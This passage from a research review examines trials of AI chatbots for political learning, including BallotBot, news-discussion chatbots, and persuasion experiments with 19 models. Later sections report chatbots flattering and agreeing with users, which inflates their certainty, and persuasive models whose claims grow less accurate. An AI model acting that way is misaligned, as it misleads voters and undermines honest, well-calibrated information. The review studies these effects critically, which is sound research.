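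The researchers could check this with their existing data by recording whether each conversation dealt with each question, then comparing gains only on questions that came up. That would separate how much the chatbot covered from how well it explained, although curious users would still get different explanations from other users.

### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether richer explanations cause learning, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive them. The simplest experiment would compare two chatbots that present the same facts about an issue in the same order and ask the user the same questions. One would state the facts briefly, and the other would add the reasons that connect them. For example, both would tell the voter that soot fell after a clean-bus law, but only the second would explain that the new buses gave off less exhaust.

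Adding reasons would also make the replies longer. A third chatbot could restate the facts in more words to match the length of the rich chatbot's replies, which would show whether people respond to the reasons or just to the extra text. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, randomly assigning people to receive links, a written explanation or a chatbot to correct misleading photo captions.

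The test would need questions about facts that every chatbot stated and questions about causes, including some about cases no chatbot mentioned, such as electric taxis. People would rate how sure they were of each answer and how well they understood the issue. If the rich explanations raised scores on the questions about causes, that would support the view that explanations inform people. If they raised only the ratings, that would support the view that explanations add more confidence than knowledge.

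The researchers could also test whether the user's own effort matters by randomly assigning half of each group to put every chatbot reply into their own words. This would let them vary something they control instead of counting words like "think". It would not prove that thinking is the mechanism, since the request might also make people read more slowly.

Users could still undo part of the assignment. If a voter asks the terse chatbot why soot fell, it has to either explain, which makes the two groups more alike, or refuse, which makes it odd and irritating. The experiment would still give a fair estimate of the effect of deploying one policy instead of the other, provided that the researchers kept everyone in their assigned group, but it would not directly give the effect of a higher explanatory ratio. Fresh and Shin discuss using the random assignment to estimate the effect of a feature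 among people whose conversations the assignment changed. This works only if the policy affects learning only through that feature, and a chatbot that explains more may also hold people's attention for longer.

They also suggest randomizing within the conversation. At each turn, the computer could choose at random whether to explain the next concept tersely or richly. Each test question belongs to a concept, so the researchers could compare how the same person, such as the curious voter, did on the concepts the chatbot explained richly and those it explained tersely. However, a good explanation of one concept might help her with the next, which would blur the difference. The design also couldn't separate the effects of the two kinds of explanation on a single rating of how well she understands air quality.

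An experiment comparing whole policies would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two chatbots, a tenth of a standard deviation. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting that the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation larger among people who put the replies into their own words.

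## Experiments that assign the form of the answer at random

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly varied how much political explanation people get and then tested what they know. Researchers have randomly assigned other features of an answer, such as whether people read it or discuss it with a chatbot, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and how many viewpoints it covers. Because of the random assignment, curious voters are no more likely than anyone else to get a particular kind of answer. But most of these trials changed several features at once, so it is hard to tell what effect the explanations themselves had.

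### Reading the news or discussing it

Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala report one of these trials in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*. They recruited 922 people, 427 in the United States and 495 in India, who took part in English, Spanish or Hindi. They randomly assigned each person either a plain list of news articles or a chatbot to discuss the news with. In each format, the articles came from either Google News or GPT-4o.

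The researchers used GPT-4o mainly to find news articles. It wrote queries for a news database and also made up an answer to the user's question, and the system ranked the articles by how closely they resembled that answer. Both chatbots ran on Llama 3.1 70B. So when the researchers say in their abstract that "GPT-4o users" learned more, they mean people who received the articles GPT-4o found, not people who talked to GPT-4o.

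The table compares each group with the people who read Google's list.

| Outcome | List from GPT-4o | Chatbot with GPT-4o's articles | Chatbot with Google's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Confidence | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Time spent | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rated understanding | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The standard errors are all about 0.09, so differences smaller than about 0.17 could easily be due to chance. Jaidka and Furniturewala don't state the units, but their other figures reveal them. Their model of knowledge has a residual standard error of 0.926 and accounts for 13.9% of the variation, so the standard deviation of the knowledge measure is about

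0.926 / √(1 − 0.139) ≈ 1.00.

The same calculation gives about 1 for the other three outcomes, so the effects are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.41 would move someone from the middle of the group that read Google's list to about the 66th percentile, and an effect of 0.19 to about the 58th.

The study probably measured knowledge gains with a test, although the abstract's wording, that people "reported" higher knowledge gains, sounds like a self-rating. The supplement contains sample quiz questions with an answer key, and participants answered the quiz questions before they chatted.

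Chatting had about the same effect whichever articles people received. Compared with the list from the same source, it raised knowledge by 0.35 with GPT-4o's articles and 0.33 with Google's, and confidence by 0.19 and 0.18 respectively. In a separate audit of 592,008 articles, the researchers found that GPT-4o's were less relevant and more controversial than Google's, but these differences seem to have had little effect on what people learned.

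### Time, coaching and explanation

People who chatted also spent much more time on the task, and might have learned as much from a list if they had read it for longer. The extra time would explain the whole knowledge effect if each standard deviation of time raised knowledge by about 0.6 standard deviations. That would be a strong link, but time could easily explain part of the effect. Adjusting for time would raise the usual problems of mediation analysis. The researchers list time among users' perceptions, so it may be self-rated rather than measured.

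As in the 397-conversation study, the chatbots had the quiz questions and guided people through them. People with a list had to find the relevant passages themselves. This may be one reason the chatbots did better here than in the UK trials, where people using an ordinary chatbot learned about as much as people using a search engine.

Participants who discussed the news with the chatbot also didn't always get a detailed explanation. In one sample conversation, a participant asked how Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, would affect ordinary citizens. The chatbot replied that its articles contained no specific examples and moved on to the Democrats' economic priorities. The trial is therefore good evidence for guided discussion as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from explaining reasons and causes.

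People who chatted became more confident but did not rate their understanding higher. This may be because the understanding question measured how easy the news was to understand, since it appears alongside ratings of the news's relevance, credibility and bias. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out an effect on understanding as large as the one on confidence.

### Where the 397 conversations came from

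The 397 conversations that Furniturewala and colleagues analysed probably come from this experiment. Both projects used the Arthos chatbot and asked people in the United States and India about party policies. The experiment produced 1,522 conversations, some in Hindi, while the 397 were all in English or Spanish.

The message totals in the 397-conversation study are oddly high, which also suggests that its data come from a larger pool. The chatbot opened each conversation and sent about one more message than the user did. In total, it sent 868 more (5,154 against 4,286), which implies roughly 870 conversations rather than 397. This is only an inference, because Furniturewala and colleagues don't state that their data are a subset of the experiment's.

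If the data do overlap, the two studies are not independent evidence. Their results are still compatible, because people can learn more from a chatbot than from a list even if chatbot users who get a higher share of explanation don't learn more than other chatbot users.

### Differences between women and men

Jaidka and Furniturewala also tested whether the effects differed by gender. The next table compares women and men with participants of the same gender who read Google's list. The women's group probably includes the 13 or so non-binary participants, because the researchers refer to "non-male" participants in the abstract.

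| Format | Knowledge, women | Knowledge, men | Misinformation, women | Misinformation, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List from GPT-4o | 0.35 | -0.08 | 0.17 | -0.29 |
| Chatbot with GPT-4o's articles | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.09 | -0.33 |
| Chatbot with Google's articles | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.19 | -0.18 |

Women appear to have gained more knowledge than men from both chatbots, although the difference is clear only for the chatbot that discussed Google's articles. Among people who read Google's list, men did better than women by 0.22. Among those who discussed Google's articles with a chatbot, women did better by 0.41. With GPT-4o's articles, the chatbot almost closed the gap. These figures therefore fit the title's claim that chatbots "can exacerbate" gender gaps in knowledge only if a gap in women's favour counts.

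All three comparisons for women compare another format with the same group of about 80 women who read Google's list. If those women scored low by chance, every other format would look better for women than it is, including GPT-4o's list, which raised their scores by a surprising 0.35. Comparing the chatbot that used GPT-4o's articles with GPT-4o's list avoids this problem, and in that comparison chatting raised women's knowledge by 0.27 and men's by 0.39. It is therefore unclear whether women gain more than men from chatting.

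### The misinformation result

The misinformation result is harder to interpret because the researchers label the outcome "susceptibility" in one table and "discernment", its opposite, in another. The numbers in both tables still appear to describe the same outcome with the same sign. Averaging the effects for men (about 65% of participants) and women in proportion to their numbers gives -0.19 for the chatbot with GPT-4o's articles, the same as the overall effect in the other table.

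If higher scores mean better discernment, people who discussed GPT-4o's articles became worse at recognizing misinformation, as the researchers report in the abstract. But the decline was among men, whereas the researchers report that non-male participants showed "greater declines in accuracy". If higher scores mean greater susceptibility, women did worse than men, but people who discussed GPT-4o's articles became less susceptible overall, which is the opposite of the researchers' main claim.

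Neither reading fits both claims, which also appear in *The News with ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the research. On either reading, chatting made little difference compared with a list from the same source. The estimated effects were about -0.05 with GPT-4o's articles and -0.06 with Google's, both well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that chatting makes people worse at spotting misinformation.

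### A clearer text without a conversation

People can also learn more from one text than another without discussing either. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, asked Americans to read short accounts of historical events and tested them on the facts immediately afterwards. In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 in either a blog post by experts or a GPT-4o summary of about 500 words.

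In the second, about 1,900 people read about the strike and about student protests that began in 1968 and led many universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia articles that the researchers had lightly edited for length, and others read GPT-4o summaries. The researchers had GPT-4o write ordinary, liberal and conservative versions of the summaries.

In both experiments, people who read the ordinary AI summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher than people who read the human-written texts, so the average reader of an AI summary did better than about 68% of the comparison group. Readers of the slanted summaries also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the other two. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no detectable difference.

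In the first experiment, GPT-4o had an advantage because its instructions included the test questions and their answers. In the second, Karell and colleagues chose questions that people could answer from any of the texts and kept the texts to a similar length, so length and missing facts can't explain the second result. The AI summaries tended to have shorter sentences and to be easier to read, so clearer writing may have made the facts easier to remember.

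A text can be clearer without explaining more, though. The researchers didn't measure how much each text said about causes, and they tested knowledge of facts. The experiments also used only a few texts, so the result may partly reflect those particular articles.

These results don't necessarily contradict Melumad and Yun's finding that chatbots leave people with shallower knowledge than web searches do. Nobody had to search in Karell and colleagues' experiments, and participants had to recall facts from a text, which is easier than using what they had learned to write advice, as Melumad and Yun's participants did.

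### The same information with or without a chatbot

Researchers who study voting advice sites have come closest to separating the effect of information from the effect of conversation. *From buttons to bots* (2026) compared a basic site with three versions that offered more information, one through buttons on the web page and two through a chatbot. All three reduced the number of neutral or "no opinion" answers and improved users' ratings of the tool. People asked for more information with the buttons than with the chatbot. These findings suggest that voters benefit from the information whether or not they get it through a conversation.

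Kamoen and Liebrecht also compared three designs of their voting chatbot, in an experiment with 180 people. Users of the first design clicked on buttons, users of the second typed questions, and users of the third could do either. In the 90 conversations the researchers examined, people with buttons opened more explanations than people who had to type. Yet the three groups had similar levels of factual and perceived knowledge, though with about 60 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

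These chatbots gave prewritten information when people asked for it, while Jaidka and Furniturewala's chatbots led people through the material and kept asking them questions. That difference may be why chatting had a clear advantage over a list in their experiment but not over buttons on a voting site. If so, the benefit comes from guidance rather than the chat format.

### Broader answers

An answer can also cover more viewpoints without explaining any of them more fully. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this with a custom chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. They asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental abilities. The chatbot gave each person either the most relevant answer or a broader one with pros and cons and several perspectives. Both versions had a limit of about 250 words.

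People who received the broader answer had a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age, by about 0.4 standard deviations (an average rating of 3.98, compared with 3.40). Participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally useful and relevant. The difference in beliefs was almost the same in a similar experiment with a search engine (3.88 compared with 3.28), so broader information can change beliefs without a chatbot.

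Leung and Urminsky call this "belief updating", but they did not test knowledge or check the beliefs against the evidence. A more positive view of ageing may be either more accurate or less. The result shows that breadth affects what people believe, but not that it increases their knowledge.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of richer explanations. Replies had a word limit, so length probably doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers also told the broad chatbot to include additional details, so its answers may have differed in more than their range of viewpoints. Covering more viewpoints within the limit can also leave less room for explanation. If a reply about clean buses adds the opposition's complaints about cost, it has fewer words left to explain how the buses reduced soot.

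Leung and Urminsky's other experiments show how people's existing beliefs can influence the answers they get. When 768 people wrote search terms on six topics, they tended to choose terms that leaned towards what they already believed, although the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In another experiment, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to a query that the researchers had chosen at random, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Readers of those two answers ended up half a standard deviation apart in their beliefs about nuclear energy, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. If people had chosen their own queries, their earlier beliefs could have caused part of that difference.

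### Brief and detailed explanations

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, randomly assigned people to brief or detailed explanations of political material, but did not test political knowledge. In their study, 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right and rated their confidence in each decision. They then saw GPT-4's classification with an explanation, and could change their answer and confidence rating.

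People became more confident after seeing the AI's classification and explanation, whether or not the classification matched the usual label for the article's publisher. Some of the increase may have come from considering the article a second time. The odds of changing a decision were about three times as high for people who saw detailed explanations as for people who saw brief ones. If 10% of decisions changed after a brief explanation, for example, about 25% would change after a detailed one.

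Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an AI's answers to trivia questions more when its explanations were longer. But changing a decision is not necessarily a mistake. A detailed explanation might help readers notice loaded wording they had missed, or it might just make the AI seem more authoritative. We can't tell which happened from the publisher's label, because a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article. Wang and colleagues could test this by asking people to classify new articles without the AI's help. If those who had read detailed explanations noticed more loaded wording, they would have learned something from the detail.

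## Does confidence keep pace with knowledge, and does the knowledge last?

Even when a test shows that people have learned something, their confidence may have risen more than their knowledge. If the voter answers 4 out of 10 questions correctly with an average confidence of 50%, and later answers 6 correctly with an average confidence of 75%, she knows more, but her overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 15.

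### Knowing which answers to doubt

Overconfidence compares average confidence with average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the voter knows which of her answers are wrong. If she gets six of ten answers right and gives all ten 75%, she can't tell which four to check. Another voter might give 95% to each of her six right answers and 45% to each of her four wrong ones. Her average is also 75%, so she is just as overconfident, but she knows which answers to check before she votes. Someone who gives every answer 60% and gets 60% right isn't overconfident on average, but her confidence doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong.

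*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of how people judge their own thinking, treats calibration (how closely people's overall confidence matches their accuracy) as a separate ability from being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls the second ability discrimination. A simple way to measure it is to subtract a person's average confidence in wrong answers from their average confidence in right ones. A voter who is 75% confident in every answer scores zero, and a voter who is more confident when she is right scores above zero. Some researchers instead use the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that people's habits in using a rating scale can distort it.

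Researchers can't directly compare a single rating of how well someone understands an issue with a test score, because a 5 out of 7 isn't a percentage. They also can't use one rating to compare confidence in right and wrong answers. The 397-conversation study and the news-format experiment both relied on such ratings, so neither can show whether anyone became overconfident. In the news-format experiment, chatting raised knowledge by more standard deviations than it raised confidence, but a standard deviation of knowledge isn't equivalent to a standard deviation of confidence.

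*Decomposing political knowledge* points out that researchers also need a confidence rating for each answer to tell misinformed people, who are sure of something false, from uninformed people, who don't know.

### BallotBot and the official voter guide

Ash and colleagues collected such ratings in their trial of BallotBot. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and randomly assigned each of them one of three measures on the November ballot. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let local governments expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

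About half of the voters got the official guide's pages on their measure. The rest got BallotBot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini and drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then took a five-question quiz, with their guide pages or BallotBot open as they answered. They earned 20 cents for each right answer and rated, from 1 to 4, how certain they were of each answer. Two questions were "basic", with answers on the first page or two of the guide, and the other three were "in-depth", with answers further on.

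The table shows the results for guide users and the difference that BallotBot made, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Basic: guide users | Basic: effect of BallotBot | In-depth: guide users | In-depth: effect of BallotBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 82.1% | -0.9 points (1.5) | 75.7% | +13.7 points (1.3) |
| Seconds per question | 52.6 | +5.5 (2.0) | 67.6 | -6.9 (2.2) |
| Certainty, 1 to 4 | 3.34 | +0.01 (0.07) | 3.23 | +0.05 (0.03) |
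| Sure of a wrong answer | 12.3% | +1.6 points (1.3) | 24.8% | -13.6 points (1.6) |
| Unsure of a right answer | 9.0% | -0.6 points (1.2) | 13.5% | +2.2 points (1.7) |

BallotBot users did 18% better than guide users on in-depth questions and took 10% less time. They did no better on basic questions and took longer. The time saving is less certain than the gain in accuracy. It shrank to about 4% and was no longer statistically significant when Ash and colleagues analysed the logarithm of response time, which gives very slow answers less weight.

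BallotBot users got more answers right than guide users but were, on average, no surer of their answers. The second view would predict the reverse. As a rough illustration, suppose each step on the certainty scale is worth 25 percentage points, so that a 4 means 100%. On in-depth questions, guide users would then have been slightly overconfident (about 81% confident and 76% right) and BallotBot users slightly underconfident (about 82% confident and 89% right).

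Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and conclude that the chatbot improved people's "ability to judge their own performance". But this could simply be because they made fewer mistakes. Wrong answers to in-depth questions fell by 56%, from 24.3% to 10.6%, and confident wrong answers fell by 55%. When BallotBot users did get something wrong, they were apparently about as sure of it as guide users were, so there is no sign that the chatbot made them better at recognizing their own mistakes.

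The figures for confident mistakes also seem inconsistent. According to the table, guide users were sure of a wrong answer 24.8% of the time but gave a wrong answer only 24.3% of the time. The first figure can't exceed the second if both are shares of the same answers, so the researchers may have calculated one of them on a different basis.

### Learning or looking things up

Because BallotBot stayed open during the quiz, voters who answered correctly may have learned the answer or just looked it up. They seem to have looked up many answers. In the researchers' logs, 2,376 of the 6,805 messages participants sent to BallotBot (35%) included a pasted survey question. If nobody pasted the same question twice, those messages covered about two thirds of all the quiz questions that BallotBot users faced.

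Ash and colleagues worded the answers differently from the guide so that people couldn't easily find them with a text search. Guide users therefore had to read until they reached the right passage, while BallotBot could find it for its users. This would explain why BallotBot helped with facts deep in the document and not with those on the first page. It probably didn't help by explaining more than the guide did, since its replies averaged 96 words and the guide has four or five pages on each measure.

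The label "in-depth" also describes where a question's answer appears, not how much understanding the question requires. One in-depth question asks what fraction of Californians live in places that already have rent control. Others ask about consequences, such as why rent control might reduce school funding, but a voter could answer those too by copying what the chatbot told her.

A few answers in the key are debatable. One question is how the minimum wage affects smaller businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The answer marked correct is that it benefits local economies, which is what supporters claimed. A voter who chose the opponents' claim, that it hurts smaller businesses by raising costs, got no credit, even though lower profits for local businesses is marked correct in another question in the pool.

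BallotBot encouraged people to seek more information. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions that mattered to their vote, and later they could research one of them without pay. BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds on this research, compared with about 25 seconds for guide users, though the two groups were equally likely to say they had found an answer. At the end, 11.6% of BallotBot users opened information on another ballot measure, compared with 6.8% of guide users.

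To measure how burdensome people found the work, Ash and colleagues asked how much participants would want to be paid to answer one more question. The average was about 45 cents with either tool. The tools differed only among participants who had known little about the measure and had just seen their quiz score. In that group, BallotBot users asked for 6 cents less than guide users (standard error 2.5). People may need evidence that a tool has helped them before they expect it to save them effort.

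### A week later without the tools

Ash and colleagues invited participants back a week later for a three-question quiz, taken without the guide or the chatbot. About 80% returned. BallotBot's advantage had disappeared. Guide users got 66.2% right, and BallotBot users scored 0.3 points lower (standard error 1.7). On in-depth questions, guide users' scores had fallen from 76% to 65%, and BallotBot users' scores from 89% to about 65%.

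This is stronger evidence of no difference than the UK trial's comparison of chatbots and search engines, because the estimates are more precise. For in-depth questions, the 95% interval runs from about -4.6 to 3.6 points, so even its upper end is well below the original gain of 13.7 points.

It doesn't quite show that people forgot everything, though. The pool had six in-depth questions for each measure, and the first quiz used three of them. If the computer chose questions for the second quiz independently, about half of the in-depth ones were new to the person answering. Even remembering every fact BallotBot had found would have helped little on those. If BallotBot users had kept their whole gain on the repeated questions, they would have scored about 7 points higher than guide users on in-depth questions overall. The interval excludes a difference that large, but they could have kept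 up to about half of the gain. The researchers could narrow this down by analysing repeated and new questions separately.

The trial shows that the chatbot left people no better informed than the guide did, but both groups may still have learned something. Nobody took a quiz before using the tools, and every group used a tool, so the trial can't show how much of the 66% people already knew or guessed.

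By then, BallotBot also made almost no difference to calibration. About 41% of participants' answers were either wrong ones they were sure of or right ones they were unsure of, and BallotBot's estimated effect on this share was -0.7 points (standard error 1.7).

The second survey also asked people to explain how they intended to vote. GPT-4 scored the explanations from 1 to 10 for clarity, use of evidence and how well they justified the decision. Its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human readers (correlations of 0.71 and 0.62). Guide users averaged 4.96, and BallotBot users averaged 0.17 lower (standard error 0.11), a difference that could be due to chance. There was therefore no evidence that discussing a measure with a chatbot leads people to give better reasons for their vote.

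### People who went back to their tool

Participants could keep using their tool during the week between the surveys, and about 14% opened it at least once. Ash and colleagues compared these participants with the rest.

| Second-survey outcome | People who reopened BallotBot | People who reopened the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | +9.2 points (3.1) | +2.1 points (3.7) |
| Written reasons, out of 10 | +0.37 (0.22) | +0.83 (0.22) |

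People who went back to BallotBot did better on the quiz, and people who went back to the guide wrote better reasons. Ash and colleagues see an "intriguing possibility" that chatbots help voters understand policies well enough to answer questions about them, but not deeply enough to justify a decision.

The evidence for this idea is thin, though it is plausible that a voter who reads pages of argument for and against rent control has more to draw on than one who asks for a figure. People chose whether to reopen BallotBot, and those who did were older than other BallotBot users and far less likely to be Republicans (4% compared with 18%). Adjusting for such differences and for first-quiz scores changed the results little, but it can't remove the influence of factors such as interest in the measure.

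The contrast between the tools may also be due to chance. The quiz advantage was 7.1 points larger for BallotBot than for the guide, with a standard error of about 4.8, and the advantage in written reasons was 0.47 larger for the guide, with a standard error of about 0.31. Neither difference is statistically significant. These figures also don't describe heavy users, because opening the tool once was enough to count as using it.

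Research on practising skills with AI suggests that how much people learn depends on what they leave to the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request, then tested them without it. Some participants saw regular feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skills. Compared with participants who didn't see it, they had about half the odds of requesting complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and did better on the test (odds ratio 1.51). If 60% of answers would have been right without the feedback, about 69% would be right with it. Offering points for using less help made no detectable difference.

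The result concerns a skill, fractions, so it may not apply to voters learning facts about a ballot measure. But researchers could show a BallotBot user a similar message, saying that she had pasted in four of five questions and might not remember the answers. This would test whether the gain on the first quiz fades because people rely on the chatbot instead of remembering the answers themselves.

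A team at the University of Chicago is running a preregistered study that may soon provide more evidence on how long the effects last. It tests CivicChats, a chatbot that discusses ballot measures and has a mode that asks users what their position depends on. According to the university's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, the researchers will compare the chatbot with other kinds of tools on voters' understanding, confidence in their decisions and quality of reasons. They will also look at how stable these outcomes are, according to the team's own account, *CivicChats*.

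### Feeling informed

Ash and colleagues found that BallotBot's advantage over the guide faded, which they could not have learned by only asking users whether they had learned something. The German study of a voting-advice chatbot relied on that kind of question. Its participants spent a median of about ten minutes with the chatbot, and half of them rated their gain in understanding between 4 and 6 out of 7.

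Frequent chatbot users reported the largest gains. Compared with people who had rarely or never used chatbots, weekly users had 2.2 times the odds of giving a higher rating, and daily users 2.4 times. Enthusiasm for AI may explain part of this, because people with a positive attitude toward AI tended to use chatbots more and also gave higher ratings. The researchers put usage and attitude in separate models, so the results don't show whether usage is related to ratings after accounting for attitude. The model with attitude fitted the ratings better.

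People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a higher gain as people with a master's degree or more. That may be good news, because ordinary voting-advice sites mostly attract educated users. But people who start with less knowledge may also find it harder to tell whether an explanation has left something out.

The study is good evidence that people found the chatbot useful and felt informed afterwards. That feeling may affect whether they use the tool again or stop looking for information. But the study had no comparison group either, so it can't show whether the party programmes or a search engine would have made people feel as informed. The interviews contain hints of learning. One person said that the chatbot "hasn't changed my opinion, but it has helped me categorize parties". A test could have checked this by asking which party holds which position.

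The same interviewee had accepted the chatbot's recommendations until the interviewer mentioned that they might be inaccurate. The interviewee remembered only then that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed. A chatbot that always agrees with people might make them more confident without telling them anything new.

### Agreeable chatbots and overconfidence

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with and flatter users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments on personal conflicts, talking to a sycophantic chatbot made participants more convinced that they were in the right.

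*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political issues with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. Americans discussed gun control with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to question them. A fourth group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and health care, and added newer models.

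Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Users of the validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence. In the third experiment, the researchers separated validation from facts. The added certainty came mainly from one-sided facts, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

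Measuring overconfidence in the calibration sense requires a correct answer, and an opinion about whether gun control is right or wrong has none. The self-ratings come closer to showing overconfidence, since a short chat about politics can't have made anyone more intelligent. These effects came from chatbots given special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes.

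Ordinary chatbots can still make people more confident without good reason. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, but those numbers also fit "any increasing numbers", so they can't reveal a mistake. Over three rounds, people who used an unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident in their guesses. The effect was small (0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.43), but the chatbot behaved much like one told to supply confirming examples.

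People can also be overconfident about work they do with an AI's help. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), AI users scored about 3 points above a published norm on problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The lowest scorers usually overrate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared among the AI users. They weren't compared with a randomly assigned group, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overestimate was due to the AI.

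Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is more encouraging. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or estimate a tax bill, and asked which way they were leaning. For each decision, the computer randomly assigned people to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with no chat, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations and they became more confident.

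At least some of the added confidence came with better answers, though these averages don't show whether confidence rose in proportion to accuracy. The most likely reason for the improvement is that the chatbot supplied information people lacked, even if it slanted its choice of arguments. Opinions converged more in conversations where it stated more objective facts. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer of these facts, and opinions converged no more with it than without a chat.

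The length of the chatbot's replies mattered less than their content. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed an instruction to be concise, its first replies grew from 40 to 84 words, but the share of considerations supporting the user's side stayed about the same. But most of their tasks were economic, and they caution that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identities, as politics often is.

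## When a detailed explanation argues for one side

Most of the chatbots in the studies so far had instructions to inform people or had no instructions about politics. But a chatbot can also argue for one side, because its company wants it to or because a user asks for the case for a policy. It can also get facts wrong without favouring anyone. A voter who reads a detailed explanation from such a chatbot may end up with more true beliefs, more false ones, or both.

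### Counting claims

The largest experiments on this are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published in *Science*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

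In each conversation, the model was instructed to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. One was to give plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and a basic version was just to be as persuasive as possible. The factual strategy worked best, moving people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic version.

To find out why, the researchers measured "information density", the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and in a sample its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Despite its name, the measure is a total, not a rate per word, so a conversation can score highly just by being long.

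Information density also differs from how fully a text explains something, since a bare list of dates and budgets would score very highly. These experiments are therefore evidence about the effects of factual detail, and only indirectly about the effects of giving reasons and causes.

Strategies that produced more claims also persuaded people more, with an average correlation of 0.76. That correlation is very uncertain (interval 0.05 to 0.99) because each comparison included only eight strategies. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and this estimate is more precise (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

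Random assignment shows which strategy worked best, but instructing a model to use facts may change its tone or the length of its replies as well as the number of claims it makes, so the effect of the claims themselves is an inference.

Conversation also persuaded people more than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o (2.9 points) and 52% for GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). Part of this advantage may come from length, since a nine-minute conversation can include far more than 200 words. In a smaller study, Argyle and colleagues (2025) did not find that interacting with an AI persuaded people much more than a single generic message did.

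### More claims and more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. In a sample, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' cutoff for accuracy. The share of accurate claims was lower when the most persuasive models used the most persuasive strategy.

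| Model | Accurate claims, factual strategy | Accurate claims, other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

So telling a model to rely on facts made a smaller share of its claims accurate, but users also got many more claims, so they could still see more accurate ones overall. With the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That works out to roughly 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones per conversation with the most persuasive combination, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average conversation.

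If people always came to believe the same fraction of the claims they read, true or false, the most persuasive conversations would leave them with about three times as many new true beliefs and seven times as many new false ones. Whether that makes them better informed depends partly on how much harm the false beliefs do. For example, someone who learns ten correct facts about air quality and one wrong date for the election may not be better informed overall.

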